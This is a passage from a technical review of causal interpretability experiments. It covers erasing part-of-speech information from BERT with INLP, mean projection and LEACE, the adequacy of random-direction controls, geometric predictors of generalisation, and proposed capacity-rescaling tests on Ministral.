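Erasure experiments change the vectors directly. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the output layer could still predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until new classifiers are barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

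Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly on unmasked text. Erasing 12 coarse part-of-speech tags required removing 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent for the random control. Erasing 45 finer tags required removing 585 directions and lowered accuracy to 12.3 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for the control.

Erasing a separable property did not always reduce accuracy. Linear probes identified whether a word starts a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information raised word-prediction accuracy from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. The output layer therefore doesn't appear to need this property, even though it is easy to read from the layer's input. Earlier layers may still use it, since erasing phrase-boundary information on masked text had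 its largest effect in the middle layers.

INLP's weakness is that removing so many dimensions, here 585 of 768, is likely to damage other information. Even the random control lost more than a third of its accuracy. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments with two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, from the mean of all other vectors to the category's own mean. LEACE uses the labels to find a similarly small set of directions and provably removes all linear information about the property.

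| Tags and text | Unchanged BERT | Random directions removed | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 fine tags, unmasked | 94.1% | 93.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| 45 fine tags, masked | 57.0% | 56.7% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| 12 coarse tags, unmasked | 94.1% | 94.1% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| 12 coarse tags, masked | 57.0% | 56.9% | 48.6% | 50.4% |

The percentages are word-prediction accuracies, and the random control shown is for mean projection. Each result comes from a single run, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from the runs they repeated. Erasing the tags clearly lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions.

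### How fair are the random controls?

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not reproduce the original INLP result for the fine tags. On unmasked text, erasing the tags reduced accuracy to 14.6 per cent, but removing random directions reduced it further, to 4.9 per cent. They conclude that this version of the experiment cannot establish a causal link.

However, the random control removed more dimensions than the erasure did. INLP needed 765 directions in this run, and removing 765 random directions leaves only three of BERT's 768 dimensions. On masked text, INLP needed 900 directions, which overlapped so much that removing them eliminated only 440 independent dimensions. Removing 900 random directions wiped out the whole vector. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't use part of speech.

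Removing random directions is too mild a control for the targeted methods. On masked text, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.97 after removing 45 random directions and 0.78 after mean projection for the fine tags. For this kind of projection, the squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that remains, so mean projection removes about 39 per cent of the squared length, compared with 6 per cent for the random directions.

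Another result from the same experiments compares changes of more similar size. Removing 240 random directions left a cosine similarity of 0.83 and an accuracy of 54.3 per cent. Erasing the fine tags with LEACE changed the vectors slightly less, with a similarity of 0.86, but accuracy fell to 37.6 per cent. The size of the change therefore cannot explain the damage. BERT's output layer depends much more on the directions that distinguish the tags than on random directions.

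Both studies also tried to restore performance by giving the altered vectors the correct tag and retraining the output layer. With the fine tags erased by mean projection, accuracy on masked text rose to 67.0 per cent, ten points above the unchanged model. This gain does not show that the method removed only part-of-speech information, because the correct tag adds information about the hidden word. A probe on the original vectors recovered the tag only 78 per cent of the time. Retraining alone can also help. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to vectors with nothing erased raised accuracy on unmasked text by three to four points.

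### Grammar or word identity

Removing the directions that distinguish part-of-speech tags also removes differences between words, which the output layer needs to choose a word. For a tag that covers only one word, such as the Penn tag for "to", identifying the tag is the same as identifying the word. The experiments therefore show that the output layer uses these directions, but they don't show that BERT first determines the part of speech and then uses it to choose the word.

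When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part-of-speech tags on masked text, BERT's accuracy fell by 74 percentage points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but only by 12 for verbs and 9 for nouns. Conjunctions and determiners are closed classes with few words, so the class almost determines the word. A noun tag leaves thousands of candidates, and BERT needs other information to choose between them.

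The errors suggest that the erased directions carried grammatical information. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected. They also ran a part-of-speech tagger on the predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predicted words that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 before the erasure to 3,982 after it.

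Erasing random word-level tags, like those in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, would show how much of the damage could come from losing word identity alone.

### Comparison with capacity in masked and unmasked text

Capacity and erasure show different patterns across the masked and unmasked conditions. Capacity for parts of speech is higher overall on unmasked text, so if higher capacity meant that the model relied more on part of speech, erasure should do more damage there.

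Whether erasing the fine tags by mean projection did more damage on masked or unmasked text depends on the measure. Accuracy fell 28 percentage points below the random control on unmasked text and 22 points below it on masked text. As a share of the control's accuracy, however, the loss was larger on masked text, at 40 per cent compared with 30 per cent. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the change in the whole distribution of predicted words, was also larger on masked text, at 2.09 compared with 1.63. For the coarse tags, all three measures showed more damage on masked text.

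The two tasks also differ in difficulty, since BERT has to infer the word only when the text is masked. Two conditions are too few to establish a relationship between capacity and use, but these results do not support the idea that part of speech matters more when capacity is higher.

Capacity also fails to match the causal results layer by layer. Elazar and colleagues erased a property from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers process the altered vectors. On unmasked text, erasing coarse part of speech had its largest effect at layer 11, a drop of 41 percentage points relative to the control, but capacity for parts of speech falls towards the last layers. Erasing named-entity labels also had its largest effect at layer 11, a drop of 31 points, although capacity for these labels barely changes with depth.

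On masked text, erasing coarse part of speech had the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12. Only the effect at layer 12 fits the rise in masked capacity with depth. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, repeated the experiment on BERT and found the effect concentrated in layer 11. In the same comparison, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, so the profile across layers also depends on the method.

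Later layers can rebuild what the experiment removes, so these disagreements do not refute capacity. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers on unmasked text, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. Erasure from later layers led to losses of 17 to 46 points. Erasure at layer 11 may do so much damage partly because only one layer remains to rebuild what was removed.

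A linear probe could find almost no information about the tag in the altered vectors, but it could read the tag again in later layers. Those layers must have reconstructed the tag from other information, such as what remained of the word and its context. At least in BERT, then, nonlinear processing can restore a category after its linear separation has disappeared.

### Changing activations in larger models

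Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, and activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Both can show whether a change at one layer affects the answer, but they show that the separation is responsible only if the experiment changes the separation independently of everything else.

A model's behaviour can change much more than the separation between its categories. Cheng and Kriegeskorte changed models' answers by shifting the vectors for all texts by the same amount in the same direction, which preserves every distance between them. Yang and colleagues switched off induction heads in Llama 2, which ruined accuracy but left the categories separable.

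These results show that a model can separate the categories and still answer incorrectly, but they leave open whether it needs the separation to answer correctly. Testing that would require changing the separation while keeping the readout aligned with the categories.

Patching has a different limitation, because copying a whole vector transfers everything in it along with the category information. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, some states copied from reasoning texts helped a model reach the right answer. These vectors therefore contain something useful, but the improvement doesn't show that they help because a category is easy to separate.

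### Prediction during training

A measure of geometry could help predict a network's behaviour even if the geometry plays no causal role. Chou and colleagues' work on grokking provides some evidence for this, but it used small feed-forward networks and transformers trained on single tasks, not language models.

Critical dimension started to fall before test accuracy rose. Roughly 20 to 80 per cent of its total decline on training data came before the rise in accuracy, as did 5 to 50 per cent of its decline on test data. The early decline is therefore some indication that the network will generalise. At the low end of the range for test data, however, most of the decline came during or after the rise in accuracy.

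Chou and colleagues also examined an earlier report of grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That experiment had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. During the delay before test accuracy improved, critical dimension rose and probe accuracy fell, so the representation was getting worse. The delay and both changes disappeared under standard training.

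This comparison varied the training recipe, which affects both the representation and the readout. It shows that geometric measures can distinguish two kinds of delayed improvement, but not that a change in critical dimension caused the change in accuracy. The study also separated representation from readout only at the last linear layer, so it gives little evidence about how intermediate layers use the categories.

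### Prediction on new categories

A separate study by Chou and colleagues used the geometry of familiar categories to predict how well image classifiers would handle new ones. It used the effective dimension from GLUE and a further quantity called effective utility, Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1. With Ψ included, the relationship between capacity, radius and dimension becomes

α = Ψ(1 + R⁻²)/D

Utility approaches zero as the clouds collapse to points, so capacity stays finite even though R⁻² grows without limit. This corrects the shorter formula's problem with small clouds.

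Chou and colleagues trained networks with different architectures and training settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the training data and 88 to 95 per cent on test data. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its features to recognise new classes. Networks with lower dimension and lower utility on the original classes tended to do worse on the new classes.

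Lower dimension normally raises capacity. A network whose clouds are easier to separate on the training categories can therefore have features that are less useful for other categories. Chou and colleagues suggest that such networks have become too specialised. The pattern did not hold for noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

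They next applied the rule to 20 architectures trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Each had two sets of weights, and the newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. The rule was to choose the set with both higher dimension and higher utility. It gave a prediction for 14 architectures and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent) on nine new datasets. Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 per cent of the time, apparently across all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons covered by the rule, that method was right in 40 (32 per cent).

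Only 12 of the 27 predictions for the three vision transformers were correct, compared with 80 of 99 for the other architectures. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so the comparisons are not independent. A marker that works for image classifiers may not work for language models, and even a reliable marker doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure.

### Changing a value along its separating direction

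A causal test has to change the activations in a way that matches the claim. To test whether Ministral uses an input value's position along the direction that separates True from False, researchers could move the value along that direction instead of erasing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied this approach to grammar by modifying the encoded information. It contrasts this with earlier experiments that only removed information or used gradients to change activations in a less controlled way.

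Logic problems suit this kind of experiment because the rules determine the correct answer after an input is changed. Suppose the model is about to evaluate "left and right", and both inputs are True. Moving the vector from the True side of the left-input direction to the False side should change the answer to False. If the right input is False, the same movement should leave the answer unchanged. For "or", the movement should change the answer only when the right input is False, and for "xor" it should always change the answer.

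General damage to the vector would not produce this pattern, because every movement is the same size. The experiment should also include random movements of the same length and movements along the right-input direction. If the answers follow the rules only for the intended input, the model reads that input's value along the tested direction or one close to it.

### Changing capacity while keeping the centres fixed

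This kind of test moves a vector from one category to the other, but radius and dimension describe how vectors vary within a category. Even a successful test would therefore not show that capacity matters. Testing capacity requires changing the variation within categories while keeping their centres fixed.

One way is to split each activation vector h into three parts:

h = m + a + b

Here m is the mean of all vectors, a is the part of h − m that lies along the differences between category centres, and b is the rest. The altered vector is

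h′ = m + a + s · b

where s is a number chosen by the researcher. At every category centre, b is zero, so the centres don't move. With s below 1, the clouds shrink in the other directions and capacity normally rises. With s above 1, they expand and it normally falls. After researchers have estimated the centres on separate data, they can apply the change without knowing the label of each new text.

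Suppose a representation has two coordinates, where the second gives the label and the first only adds variation. Shrinking the first coordinate raises capacity, but a readout along the differences between category centres gives exactly the same output as before, because it uses only the second coordinate. A model that reads only the second coordinate would not benefit either, unless rescaling made that coordinate larger relative to the rest of the vector.

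Rescaling needs a separate check because transformers adjust the length of each vector before using it. Shrinking b gives the category a larger share of the rescaled vector, which could help the model. Repeating the experiment with the original rescaling factor would show how much of any improvement comes from this effect.

The control needs a change of equal size that doesn't shrink the clouds. Random directions are one option, but BERT's tolerance of them suggests they may be too mild. A harder control gives each vector the change calculated for another text in the same category, which keeps the centres fixed and the lengths of the changes the same. With s = 0.5, the intended change halves the spread in b, while the control increases it by about 12 per cent if the texts vary independently. The control also mixes in content from another text, so researchers should count confusions between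 the categories separately from other errors.

Researchers could also test the effect of dimension by concentrating the variation in fewer directions without changing its overall size. For spherical clouds with a radius of 1 and ten dimensions, halving the radius raises capacity about as much as halving the dimension. If capacity itself affects behaviour, these two changes should have similar effects. If only one helps, the model is responding to something more specific than capacity.

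In Ministral, the experiment could change the vectors at a parent node just before the model writes the result. Researchers would measure capacity and the accuracy of the parent's value for a range of s. They would also measure capacity in later layers, in case the model undoes the change. If accuracy falls as capacity falls, and by more than in the control, the separation contributes to the calculation. If accuracy stays high while capacity drops to the baseline in all the remaining layers, the model can do the calculation without the separation.
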